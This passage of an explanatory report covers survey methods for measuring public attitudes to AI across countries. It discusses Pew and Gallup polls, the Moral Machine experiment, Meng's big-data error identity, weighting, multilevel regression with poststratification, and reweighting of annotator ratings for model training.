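In probability sampling, pollsters select people at random, and everyone in the sampling frame has a known chance of selection. They don't need a list of every adult. World Bank documentation for a survey of many economies describes a common method for face-to-face interviews. The organisers divide a country into small areas, group them by location or size, and draw some at random, giving areas with more people a higher chance of selection. Interviewers then follow a random route through each selected area.

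Suppose a town has 4,000 adults and a village has 400, and interviewers question 10 people in each place they visit. The town is ten times as likely to be chosen, but if it is, each adult there has a 1 in 400 chance of being interviewed, compared with 1 in 40 in the village. These differences cancel out, so everyone has the same overall chance of being interviewed.

Face-to-face interviews can include people who have no telephone or cannot read. Pew Research Center used them in ten of the 25 countries it surveyed in 2025, including India, Kenya and Brazil. All ten except Israel are middle-income. In most of the other countries, Pew interviewed people by phone, according to its *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025). A comparison of richer and poorer countries is therefore partly a comparison of interview methods, and people may answer differently in person than by phone.

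In the United States, Pew uses a panel whose members answer mostly online. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), Pew mails invitations to randomly chosen home addresses and asks the adult with the next birthday to take part. The address file covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. On an opt-in panel, by contrast, people find the website themselves, so nobody can calculate their chance of selection.

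Even so, self-selection does not disappear. About 87% of the panel members whom Pew invited to its February 2026 survey took part. But once Pew counts everyone who ignored the original letter or later left the panel, the response rate is 3%. The resulting error is:

error = share who did not answer × (support among those who answered − support among those who did not)

If 60% of the people who answered favoured a rule, but only 50% of the 97% who didn't answer did, the poll would overstate support by 9.7 points before weighting (0.97 × 10). Pew tries to keep the two groups similar by paying more to people who seldom answer surveys, interviewing some members by phone and weighting the results. The panel also covers many subjects, so people's feelings about AI probably had little effect on whether they joined, which is an advantage over a study that advertises for people willing to talk to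 chatbots.

Ipsos interviewed people mainly online for earlier editions of its AI Monitor, and warned in its notes that samples in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa were more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Answers to some of its questions vary with income. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that 70% of workers with high incomes said AI had saved them time in the past year, compared with 60% of those with middle incomes and 54% of those with low incomes. If 50% of the workers in a country's sample had high incomes, 30% middle and 20% low, the sample would give a national figure of 64%. If the true shares were 10%, 30% and 60%, the correct figure would be 57%.

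### Two polls with opposite headlines

Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, presents optimism as the main result of Gallup's poll, in which positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. In Pew Research Center's poll, however, which also covered 37 countries, only Israel had more people who were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned. The choice of countries cannot explain this contradiction, since some countries, including Nigeria and Singapore, were in both polls and came out positive only in Gallup's.

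Pew and Gallup asked different questions about feelings toward AI. Pew asked people whether they were more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The median across countries was 37% for "more concerned" and 41% for "equally both". Gallup tried a similar choice, between "hopeful" and "worried", in test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that participants resisted choosing. One woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup therefore asked a separate yes/no question about each emotion.

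Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* reports that, on average, 72% of respondents felt curious, happy or excited, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. These add up to 113%, so at least 13% must have reported feelings of both kinds. Gallup's decision to count curiosity as positive also matters, because people can be curious about something they dislike. Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano* reports that in the median country, 64% were curious, but only 39% were happy and 34% excited.

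Gallup also put its questions on AI use and attitudes only to people who had first said they were aware of AI. This is reasonable, because a feeling about something unfamiliar means little, but it means the results don't describe all adults. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that 81% of adults in the median country were aware of AI tools. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 25 countries, most adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. In a country with 81% awareness, at least 62% of those aware would have to agree to make a majority of all adults (0.5 ÷ 0.81). If only half of adults were aware, 95% agreement among them would amount to 47.5% of all adults.

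### Jobs, awareness and schooling

In 34 of the 37 countries Pew surveyed, people leaned towards expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) gives medians of 46% for fewer jobs, 9% for more and 25% not sure. In some middle-income countries, about four in ten or more were unsure.

Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) gives separate medians for richer and poorer countries.

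| | 18 high-income countries | 18 middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 55% | 36% |
| Not sure about jobs | 22% | 34% |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| More concerned than excited | 40% | 31% |
| More excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
| Have heard nothing at all | 9% | 28% |

In many of the middle-income countries, people with more education were more likely to expect job losses. Pew attributes much of this gap to less educated people being unsure, rather than expecting AI to create jobs or make no difference. Pew Research Center (2025) counted people in middle-income countries as more educated if they had finished upper secondary school, but in high-income countries they also needed some education beyond that. Comparing university graduates with everyone else might give a different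 result.

In about half of the countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are more likely to expect job losses. But in many countries they are more optimistic about AI overall. A sample of well-informed people can therefore overstate the public's pessimism on one question and understate it on another in the same survey. Suppose that in rich and poor countries alike, people who have heard a lot are 10 percentage points more likely than others to expect fewer jobs, and 10 points less likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Combined with Pew's medians, these invented differences would have the following effect.

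| | High-income | Middle-income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fewer jobs:** all adults | 55% | 36% | 19 points |
| **Fewer jobs:** only people who have heard a lot | 60% | 43% | 17 points |
| **Mainly concerned:** all adults | 40% | 31% | 9 points |
| **Mainly concerned:** only people who have heard a lot | 35% | 24% | 11 points |

The sample makes the two groups of countries look slightly more alike on jobs and slightly less alike on concern. On both questions, it misstates the figure for middle-income countries more than the figure for the other group, because fewer people in middle-income countries have heard a lot about AI. An online panel that mostly reaches well-informed people would have the same problem, and the errors would be larger if informed and uninformed people differed by more than 10 points.

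### Leaving out the undecided

Poll reports sometimes leave people with no opinion out of their percentages, which can make countries appear to agree when they do not.

| | Fewer jobs | More jobs or no difference | Not sure | Fewer jobs, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 67% |
| Country B | 36% | 18% | 46% | 67% |

Leaving out the undecided removes the 24-point gap between the two countries. Pollsters could then report that two-thirds of people in each country expect AI to destroy jobs, although barely more than a third of people in B do. The figure is misleading even though nobody lied and the sampling was perfect. If the undecided in B mostly have little schooling, leaving them out also has much the same effect as interviewing only educated people.

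Excluding the undecided has a milder effect on Pew's medians. The share expecting fewer jobs would rise from 55% to about 71% in high-income countries (55 ÷ 78) and from 36% to about 55% in middle-income ones (36 ÷ 66). These figures are rough because the two medians in each division can come from different countries. The gap would narrow only from 19 points to 16, but the minority view in middle-income countries would become the majority view. In the United States, where Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) puts the undecided at 14%, the share would rise from 71% to 83%.

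Keeping the undecided in the total can also mislead, because readers may assume that everyone outside the 36% disagrees. If every undecided person in the middle-income countries came to expect job losses, the share would range from 36% up to 70%. In the high-income countries, it could likewise be anywhere from 55% to 77%. These ranges overlap, so Pew's figures are consistent with the two groups of countries agreeing if everyone had formed an opinion. Pollsters can avoid most of the confusion by reporting the share with no opinion next to the others.

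The share of people with no opinion depends on how pollsters ask. When Pew offers "not sure" as an answer, it reports those who choose it separately. When it doesn't, it counts telephone respondents who say they don't know as "no answer", together with people who refuse, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Some who would have chosen "not sure" probably pick a side instead. Annotators who have to choose the best of several chatbot answers can't answer "not sure" either.

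Well-informed people can answer "not sure" too. Nobody knows what AI will do to employment over 20 years, so a labour economist could reasonably give the same answer as a person who has never heard of AI. Any study of what people value would need to treat the two separately, because more information could help someone new to the subject form a view but might not help the economist.

### Trust in the EU, the United States and China

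Pew Research Center (2026) also asked people in 12 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. In Sri Lanka, 76% of those who had heard a lot about AI trusted the EU, compared with 44% of everyone else.

Only about one in ten Sri Lankans or fewer had heard a lot about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026). The share of all Sri Lankan adults who trust the EU is therefore around 47% (0.1 × 76 + 0.9 × 44). A survey that reached only those who had heard a lot would overstate this share by nearly 30 points. Even a panel split equally between people who had heard a lot and people who had not would give 60%, a clear majority rather than a minority.

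Pew interviewed about 1,140 people per country on average, so at most roughly 110 Sri Lankan respondents had heard a lot about AI. The 76% therefore has a margin of error of at least 8 points, but a difference of 32 points is too large to be due to chance alone.

Lower trust in the EU among less informed Sri Lankans may partly reflect a lack of opinion rather than distrust. In most countries with this pattern, Pew found that people who had heard less were more often unsure. Suppose that 8% of the well-informed and 42% of the others had no opinion. Among people with an opinion, trust would be 83% in the first group and 76% in the second, a difference of only 7 points. In this invented example, much of the gap in trust comes from the difference in how many people have an opinion.

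Which power the world appeared to trust most to regulate AI depended on which countries Pew surveyed. Across the 12 countries in 2026, a median of 43% trusted China to do so, 35% the United States and 34% the EU. A year earlier, Pew had asked the same questions in 25 other countries, where people tended to trust the EU most, then the United States, then China.

The two sets of countries are very different. The 12 countries of 2026 are mostly middle-income, and none belongs to the EU:

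- **China the most trusted of the three:** Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.
- **China and the EU ahead of the United States:** Singapore.
- **All three about equal:** Chile and Thailand.
- **The United States and China about equal:** Colombia, Ghana and Peru.
- **The United States the most trusted:** the Philippines.

Of the 25 countries surveyed in 2025, 16 were high-income and nine were EU members, whose citizens were in effect rating their own regulator. Suppose trust in the EU were 60% in every high-income country and 35% in every middle-income one. The median would then be 60% in a survey of mostly high-income countries and 35% in a survey of mostly middle-income ones, without anyone changing their mind.

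Some people may also have changed their minds, since the polls were a year apart and Pew reports that views of China have improved in many countries. Pew's data cannot separate this change from the effect of which countries were polled. But the choice of countries must have had some effect, because people in middle-income countries generally view China more favourably, and people who view China favourably trust it more on AI. In Peru, for example, 57% of people with a positive view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with a negative view.

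A median also gives every country the same weight, so Singapore, with about six million people, counts as much as Pakistan, with around 250 million. Pakistan and Bangladesh have about half the population of the 12 countries, and both trusted China most, so weighting by population would probably increase China's lead. Both methods are valid, but a median describes the typical country and a weighted average the typical person, so anyone reporting what "the world" thinks has to specify which they mean.

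### The worried West

Gallup's 2026 poll included seven high-income Western countries, and they took seven of the first eight places in its ranking by worry. Among adults aware of AI, the share who felt worried was:

| Country | Worried about AI |
|---|---|
| United States | 74% |
| Netherlands | 67% |
| Canada | 64% |
| United Kingdom | 63% |
| New Zealand | 61% |
| Ireland | 60% |
| Malta | 57% |

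Margins of error ranged from about 2 to 5 points by country, so the order of countries in the middle of the table is unreliable. The gap between the United States and China is much larger than these margins, as only 36% of Americans thought AI would help their country, compared with 93% of people in China.

Western opinion on this subject is far from the world average, much as Henrich and colleagues found for many psychological traits, so a mostly Western sample would estimate that average badly. About 80% of PRISM's participants lived in Europe, North America, Australia or New Zealand. If 65% of people in the West and 35% of people elsewhere were worried, the figure from a sample with that composition would be 59%. The correct figure would be 39%, because the West has only about 12% of the world's population.

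Other polls show a similar divide. Ipsos found people in Europe and North America more likely to be nervous about AI, and people in Asia and Latin America more likely to think its benefits exceed its drawbacks. The British research firm Public First polled over 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that the United States and Canada were the most negative about AI's effect on society, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive.

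"The West" may still be too broad a label for Gallup's finding. English is an official or main language in six of its seven countries, and Gallup's Diego-Rosell told Gault that he had not yet seen results from Germany or France. In Pew's survey, 26% of Germans who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of other Germans. More than half had heard a lot, so at most about a third of all Germans were more concerned than excited, below the 37% median for Pew's countries. Germans appear worried in Public First's poll and fairly calm in Pew's, perhaps because Public First asked about society and Pew asked about people's own feelings.

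Wealth does not explain the pattern well either. South Koreans were among the most likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs and increase inequality, yet among the least likely to be mainly concerned. The other two countries where negative feelings prevailed in Gallup's poll were Egypt and Palestine. Diego-Rosell suggests that people who already live with stress may carry it over into their feelings about AI, though his data cannot confirm this.

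Frequent users also differ from other people in their country. In the United States, 68% of daily users were worried, against 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never used AI. Trust differed much more, with 45% of daily users trusting AI to give accurate information, compared with 8% of those who had never used it. Gallup cannot tell whether using AI creates trust or trust leads people to use it. Either way, a study that recruits among AI users will find more trust than exists in the population.

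### From attitudes to rules

These polls are the best available evidence of how whole populations feel about AI, but few of their questions are about how AI should behave. Worry about AI does not determine what rules a person wants. A worried American and a hopeful Nigerian might both want a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, and two equally worried neighbours might disagree about whether it should be allowed to discuss abortion. The large gap in worry between the West and other countries is therefore not evidence of a similar gap in what people want from a chatbot.

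Gallup measured trust by asking only whether people trust AI to provide accurate information. Diego-Rosell points out that trust can also involve whether people think AI is safe, fair or protective of their privacy. In the median country, 36% trusted AI's accuracy a lot or completely. In 35 of the 37 countries, more people believed AI would help their country than trusted its accuracy.

A few poll questions come closer to asking how AI should behave. In the Ipsos poll, 46% said they would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers, which suggests that many people would want a rule against such influence. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) surveyed 3,488 adults about which medical tasks AI should do and whether a person should check its work. People were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding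 insurance claims, and they largely wanted human oversight. However, the survey covered only the United States, the most worried country in Gallup's ranking.

Pollsters could put such questions to national samples elsewhere, including people who know little about AI. In Gallup's test interviews, an abstract definition of AI confused participants, so Gallup described familiar uses and named specific tools instead. Many people who had never used AI then gave reasoned answers. Someone in rural Bangladesh who has never heard of AI could still have an opinion on whether a machine that answers the phone at a clinic should tell callers that it is a machine.

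## The Moral Machine and the reweighting of unrepresentative samples

Random samples like those behind the national polls are expensive, so researchers often survey volunteers instead and try to correct afterwards for who volunteered. Volunteers on the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016, decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail and someone is bound to die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

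### Whom the volunteers spared

Each dilemma showed two outcomes as pictures, and the visitor chose the one they preferred. In one dilemma, a car that stays on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it. The software varied nine factors, including the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were humans or pets, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The factors combine into about 26 million dilemmas, far too many for an ordinary survey. Visitors saw 13 in a session and could play as often as they liked.

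For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often visitors spared one kind of character than the other. The difference for age was 49 percentage points, so visitors spared the younger characters about 75% of the time and the older ones about 25%. Visitors also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They only weakly preferred to let the car stay on course, by 6 points, or 53% against 47%.

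Awad and colleagues propose the three strong preferences as building blocks for discussing a universal machine ethics, but they accept that governments may have reasons to reject them. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, for example, had already ruled out any distinction by age.

### Disagreement among similar people

The volunteers were far from typical. Of those who filled in an optional demographic questionnaire, about 70% were men, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. If young, educated men who like technology thought alike everywhere, the answers would have differed little between countries.

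"The Moral Machine Experiment" compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and sorted them into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women over men.

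These differences match independent data, so they are not just noise. Across 72 countries, those whose Moral Machine choices differed more from those of the United States also tended to be more culturally distant from it in the World Values Survey (a correlation of 0.49). People in countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries distinguished more sharply between executives and the homeless. A heavily self-selected sample can therefore still reveal disagreement between countries.

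But the clusters don't show how large the disagreement is. The researchers standardised the scores before grouping the countries, so each country's score measured its distance from the average in units of the usual spread between countries. On this scale, countries whose preference for the young ranged from 45 to 55 points would look as far apart as countries that ranged from 10 to 90. Small samples also make countries look somewhat more different than they are. The smallest sample for any country was 101 people. If each completed one session, they would have judged about 200 dilemmas about age, and the country's score would have a margin of error of around 12 points.

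### A check on the American volunteers

To find out how much the skew mattered, the researchers reweighted the answers of US respondents only. They used the American Community Survey, a large government survey, to divide the US population into 300 cells by age, sex, income and education, and gave more weight to volunteers from cells under-represented on the website.

Reweighting made little difference. The five strongest preferences stayed in the same order and changed only slightly in size. The only preference that changed noticeably was the weak one for pedestrians over passengers. The researchers dropped the 20 cells, out of 300, that had no volunteers. These cells held less than 4% of the population, so leaving them out could change a percentage by at most 4 points.

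The check is reassuring about Americans as far as those four characteristics go, but it is little evidence about gaps between countries. The researchers note that they would have to repeat it in the other 129 countries. A website that reaches a broad public in the United States may reach only students in a poorer country, and the measured gap between the two countries would then be wrong even if the American figure were right. The check also assumes, for example, that 60-year-old women on low incomes who visited the website resemble those who did not. Awad and colleagues call this a strong assumption.

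### An option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine gave visitors no option to say that the car should ignore age or sex, so they could only try to ignore these themselves over many dilemmas. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether the lack of that option had produced the apparent preference for some lives over others.

They recruited about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom through Prolific, aiming to match each population on age, sex and ethnicity, though older people remained somewhat under-represented. Excluding those who failed attention checks left 2,352 participants. Each question was about one factor. Roughly half the participants had to choose which group the car should save, and the others could also answer that it should treat both groups equally.

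The participants who had to choose whom to save answered much as the Moral Machine's volunteers had. Together with the reweighting check, this suggests that self-selection did not badly distort the direction of American and British preferences. Adding an option to treat people equally changed the results substantially. Of the participants who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. About 80% wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every question except whether to save more lives over fewer.

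In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's comment, the Moral Machine's creators objected to the wording of the answers. The first two said that the car would "kill" one group to save another, while the third spoke only of treating lives equally. The third could just as accurately have said that the car would kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had run a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for it was still 92.6% on sex and 84.7% on social status, but 53.1% now wanted to save people who were obeying the law over people who were breaking it. On half the questions, support for equal treatment was between 16 and 27 points lower than in the first study. Some of the drop may be due to a change in participants, whom Bigman and Gray had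 recruited from a different website without matching them to the population.

The Moral Machine's creators also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who, after a session, had seen a slider for each factor and could place it in the middle to express indifference. Most still favoured the young. On social status, the most common position was the middle, although the same people's choices in the dilemmas had favoured executives over the homeless. These data are weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. Each slider started at the software's estimate of the visitor's preference, which may have influenced where people left it, and the visitors had just chosen between lives in 13 dilemmas.

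Neither method settles what people want cars to do about age. Both suggest that people don't want cars to act on the preference about social status that their forced choices revealed. A government that relied only on the original results might have concluded that the public wanted cars to discriminate, and a representative sample would not have corrected that mistake.

### Why millions of answers can be worth a few hundred

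The Moral Machine recorded so many decisions that the standard error for its age preference was only 0.08 percentage points, and the researchers left the margins of error off their chart because they were too narrow to see. But a standard error measures only the chance variation between random samples, and the volunteers were not a random sample.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived a formula for the whole error. In the notation used here, the identity that Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, presents is:

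error = r × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

The error is the difference between the average answer among participants and the average in the whole population. Here f is the fraction of the population that takes part, σ is the standard deviation of answers in the population, and r is the correlation between taking part and the answer. If participants' answers are the same on average as everyone else's, r is zero.

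To derive the identity, we code each person in the population as 1 if they take part and 0 if they don't. The participants' average differs from the population's by the covariance between this number and the answer, divided by f. The covariance is the correlation times both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing r × √(f(1 − f)) × σ by f gives the identity.

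Suppose 500,000 of the world's roughly 5 billion adults volunteer, so f is 0.0001. On a yes/no question that divides the world's adults evenly, σ is 0.5. If r is 0.001, the error is 0.001 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A random sample of about 100 people would typically be off by the same amount, since 0.5 ÷ √100 is also 0.05.

In this example, even a correlation of 0.001 reflects a considerable difference in people's readiness to volunteer. Of every 100,000 people who would say yes, 11 take part, compared with 9 of every 100,000 who would say no, so 55% of the volunteers would say yes. A website about self-driving cars could easily produce a larger difference by attracting enthusiasts.

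Doubling the number of volunteers does not help if the new ones resemble the old. With a million volunteers recruited in the same way, 55% would still say yes, which is 5 points too high. (In the identity, f doubles, but r rises to about 0.0014 and cancels the improvement.) But the conventional margin of error would shrink from 0.14 points to 0.10, making the researchers more confident in the same wrong answer. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". From a survey about the 2016 US presidential election, he estimated the correlation between taking part and reporting a vote for Donald Trump. He calculated that, with the same correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

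Size does help once a sample covers nearly everyone. The table keeps r at 0.001 and σ at 0.5.

| Share of the population taking part | √((1 − f) ÷ f) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 5 points |
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 1 | 0.05 points |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.005 points |

A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), describes how the last row misleads people into assuming that a very large sample must be nearly as good as a 99% sample, which is almost perfect. The Moral Machine's 2.3 million visitors are less than 0.05% of the world's adults. If r were 0.001 for a yes/no question, the error would be about 2.3 points, and the visitors' answers would be about as accurate as those of a random sample of 460 people.

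The errors in two countries need not cancel, either. If r, the correlation between volunteering and the answer, is 0.001 in both countries, the result for country A is off by about 1.2 points when 400,000 of its 250 million adults volunteer, and the result for country B is off by about 16 points when 1,000 of its 100 million adults do. The measured gap between the countries would then be wrong by nearly 15 points.

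### How weighting works

Researchers rarely know r, because they would need the answers of people who did not take part. They do often know how participants differ from the population in age, sex or education, and they can use this to reduce the error. Each person in a group receives the weight:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

Suppose graduates are 10% of a population but 80% of 1,000 respondents. Each graduate gets a weight of 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 0.125, and everyone else gets 0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 4.5. One non-graduate's answer then counts as much as the answers of 36 graduates.

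The result depends heavily on 200 people, so it is less precise than an unweighted result from 1,000. Survey researchers express the loss as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 1,000. Their squares add up to 800 × 0.125² + 200 × 4.5² = 4,062.5. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² ÷ 4,062.5, or about 246, and the margin of error doubles from about 3 percentage points to 6.

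The loss of precision can be well worth it. Countries A and B in the report's first example were 40 points apart on whether AI must disclose that it is a machine, but a survey of graduates alone found a gap of only 10. Suppose researchers now interview 1,000 people in each country, 800 of them graduates.

| | Graduates' share of population | Unweighted support | Weighted support | Effective sample size |
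|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40% | 78% | 74% | 500 |
| Country B | 10% | 62% | 34% | 246 |
| Gap | | 16 points | 40 points | |

Weighting recovers the true gap here because the non-graduates in each sample hold the same views as other non-graduates. Every method of this kind relies on a similar assumption and can give the wrong result when it is false. In country B, 30% of non-graduates support the rule. If the non-graduates who answer online surveys are unusual and 50% of them support it, weighted support in B would be 52% instead of 34%, and the gap would be 22 points instead of 40. The researchers could report that their weighted sample matched the census on education, but they couldn't detect the error from their data.

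### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Matching a sample on one characteristic at a time is often not enough. A sample may have the right number of women and the right number of people over 60 but hardly any women over 60. Researchers can instead weight the cells formed by combining characteristics, a method called poststratification, as the Moral Machine's creators did. But with 300 cells and 1,000 respondents, the average cell contains about three people, too few to be a good guide to everyone like them, and many cells are empty.

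Multilevel regression with poststratification is a way round this. It has four steps:

1. Divide the population into cells, such as women aged 30 to 44 with a degree who live in the north, and find out from a census how many adults each cell contains.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts a person's answer from their age, sex, education and region. The model learns about education from respondents of every age and region, so it does not need many people in each cell. Its multilevel part also estimates how much regions or age groups usually differ from one another.
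3. Use the model to estimate support in every cell, including the empty ones.
4. Multiply each cell's estimate by the number of adults in it, add up the results and divide by the total population.

When a group is small, the model relies mostly on what it would predict from similar groups. In a simple version, the share of the estimate that comes from the group's own answers is:

n ÷ (n + v ÷ t)

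Here n is the number of respondents in the group, v is the variance of individual answers and t is the variance between groups. Suppose v is 0.24, t is 0.01 and the model predicts 60% support. If 3 of 4 respondents in a group say yes, their answers get 14% of the weight, and the estimate rises from 60% to 62%. If 180 of 240 say yes, their answers get 91% of the weight, and the estimate is 74%. Both groups have 75% support in the sample, but four people are too few to show that a group is unusual.

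The next table shows how the method fills an empty cell. The figures are invented, and the simplified model adds and subtracts percentages.

| Cell | Share of population | Respondents | Support among respondents | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger graduates | 8% | 600 | 70% | 70% |
| Older graduates | 4% | 250 | 60% | 60% |
| Younger non-graduates | 38% | 150 | 50% | 50% |
| Older non-graduates | 50% | 0 | none | 40% |

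The unweighted figure is 64.5%. Ordinary weighting can't account for older non-graduates, because the sample has no answers from them. If the researchers drop that cell, as the Moral Machine's creators dropped their empty ones, they get 54% for the remaining half of the population. The model's estimate for the whole population is 47%.

However, the 40% in the last row is a guess. Older graduates are 10 points less supportive than younger ones, and the model assumes the same is true of non-graduates. If only 20% of older non-graduates actually support the rule, the national figure is 37%. Such an assumption has little effect when the empty cells hold 4% of the population, but a large effect when they hold half, as they might for an English-language survey in a country where few people speak English.

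The method also shrinks the estimated differences between countries. Suppose that 12 of 17 respondents say yes in one country and 7 of 17 in another, about as many people per country as in a typical round of the Global Dialogues. A model with the same v and t as before would pull both countries towards the average and reduce the gap from 29 points to about 12. That is a sensible estimate for any one pair, since much of the 29 points could be chance. But across sixty small samples, the estimates will be closer together than the true values are, and a reader could mistake the effect of the model for agreement.

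### Copying the ratings of missing annotators

Developers can correct training data in the same way as survey answers. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, do this by copying ratings from underrepresented groups of annotators. PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication) multiplies the usual weights by a constant to bring them close to whole numbers, rounds them, and repeats each rating that many times.

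They tested PAIR on 3,000 English-language tweets, each of which 15 annotators had marked as offensive or not, and as hate speech or not. They used 12 of the ratings for each tweet to estimate how likely people were to object to it. They then simulated a population in which half the people were more likely to object than estimated and half were less likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points depending on the test.

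| Dataset | Ratings per tweet from tolerant annotators | Ratings per tweet from strict annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Corrected with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

In the smaller unbalanced dataset, tolerant annotators are two-thirds of the pool but half the population, so they get a weight of 0.75 and strict annotators get 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2. The researchers trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on each dataset and tested it on 500 tweets held back from training.

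PAIR worked for offensive language. The researchers measured the gap between the model's estimated probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of the original annotators who had called it offensive. With the unbalanced datasets, this error grew as the two types of annotator differed more. With the corrected dataset, it stayed about as low as with the representative one.

The models' accuracy at labelling tweets as offensive or not hardly differed between datasets. An unbalanced pool changes such a label only when opinion is close to evenly split. Suppose 40% of tolerant people and 80% of strict people find a tweet offensive. The share is 60% in a balanced pool and 53% in the smaller unbalanced pool, so both pools label it offensive. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem. The problem could matter more for a chatbot than for a filter, because training on preferences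 can turn a small shift in the raters' majority into a large change in the assistant's behaviour.

PAIR did not help for hate speech. Only about 17% of ratings were positive, so the correction had few positive ratings to draw on, and the results were unstable. In some tests, the models trained on unbalanced data had smaller errors than the one trained on representative data. When the researchers repeated the analysis on tweets that had split the original annotators almost evenly, the corrected dataset did better than the unbalanced ones for both offensive language and hate speech.

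The simulation gave PAIR favourable conditions, as Eckman and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone belonged to one of two types, the type entirely explained the difference in their ratings, and the researchers knew each person's type. Real developers have to guess which characteristics matter, and age, sex and education explain little of how individuals rate AI answers. Weighting on a characteristic unrelated to the ratings reduces precision without correcting any bias. Annotators also sometimes give false information about themselves.

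Copying ratings adds no new opinions. In the corrected dataset, each tweet has 12 ratings but an effective sample size of only 8, or 12² ÷ (6 × 1² + 3 × 2²). With the 1,000 respondents in the earlier example, the developer would have to use each non-graduate's rating 36 times. The dataset would grow to 8,000 ratings, but its effective sample size would be only 246. If those 200 non-graduates happened to share an unusual preference, the model would learn it as the view of 90% of the population.

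### Several weights at once

A South Korean project, *KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), applied weights to a test of AI models rather than to training data. The test was meant to measure whether language models reflect South Korean opinion. The researchers used a language model to draft 4,000 questions from recent news, had people revise them, and surveyed 6,174 South Koreans over 19. Each question received about 219 answers on a five-point scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree".

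A model's score on a question is the share of South Koreans who chose the same answer as the model. A model that always picked the most popular answer would average only 0.45, so on a typical question less than half the country chose the most popular of the five options. The researchers also report scores calculated after merging some of the options.

People aged 60 and over were 19.96% of the population but 11.47% of the sample. Weighting by age alone would give each of them a weight of 19.96 ÷ 11.47, or 1.74. The researchers instead weighted by age and sex together, and adjusted these weights because the number of answers from each group varied by question. They then multiplied the result by separate weights for education, area of residence and income.

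Multiplying separate weights can overcorrect when the characteristics are related, as they are if half of a population is older, half has no degree, and the two halves are mostly the same people.

| | Population | Sample | Combined weight | Weighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, no degree | 40% | 10% | 6.25 | 52% |
| Older, degree | 10% | 10% | 1.56 | 13% |
| Younger, no degree | 10% | 10% | 1.56 | 13% |
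| Younger, degree | 40% | 70% | 0.39 | 23% |

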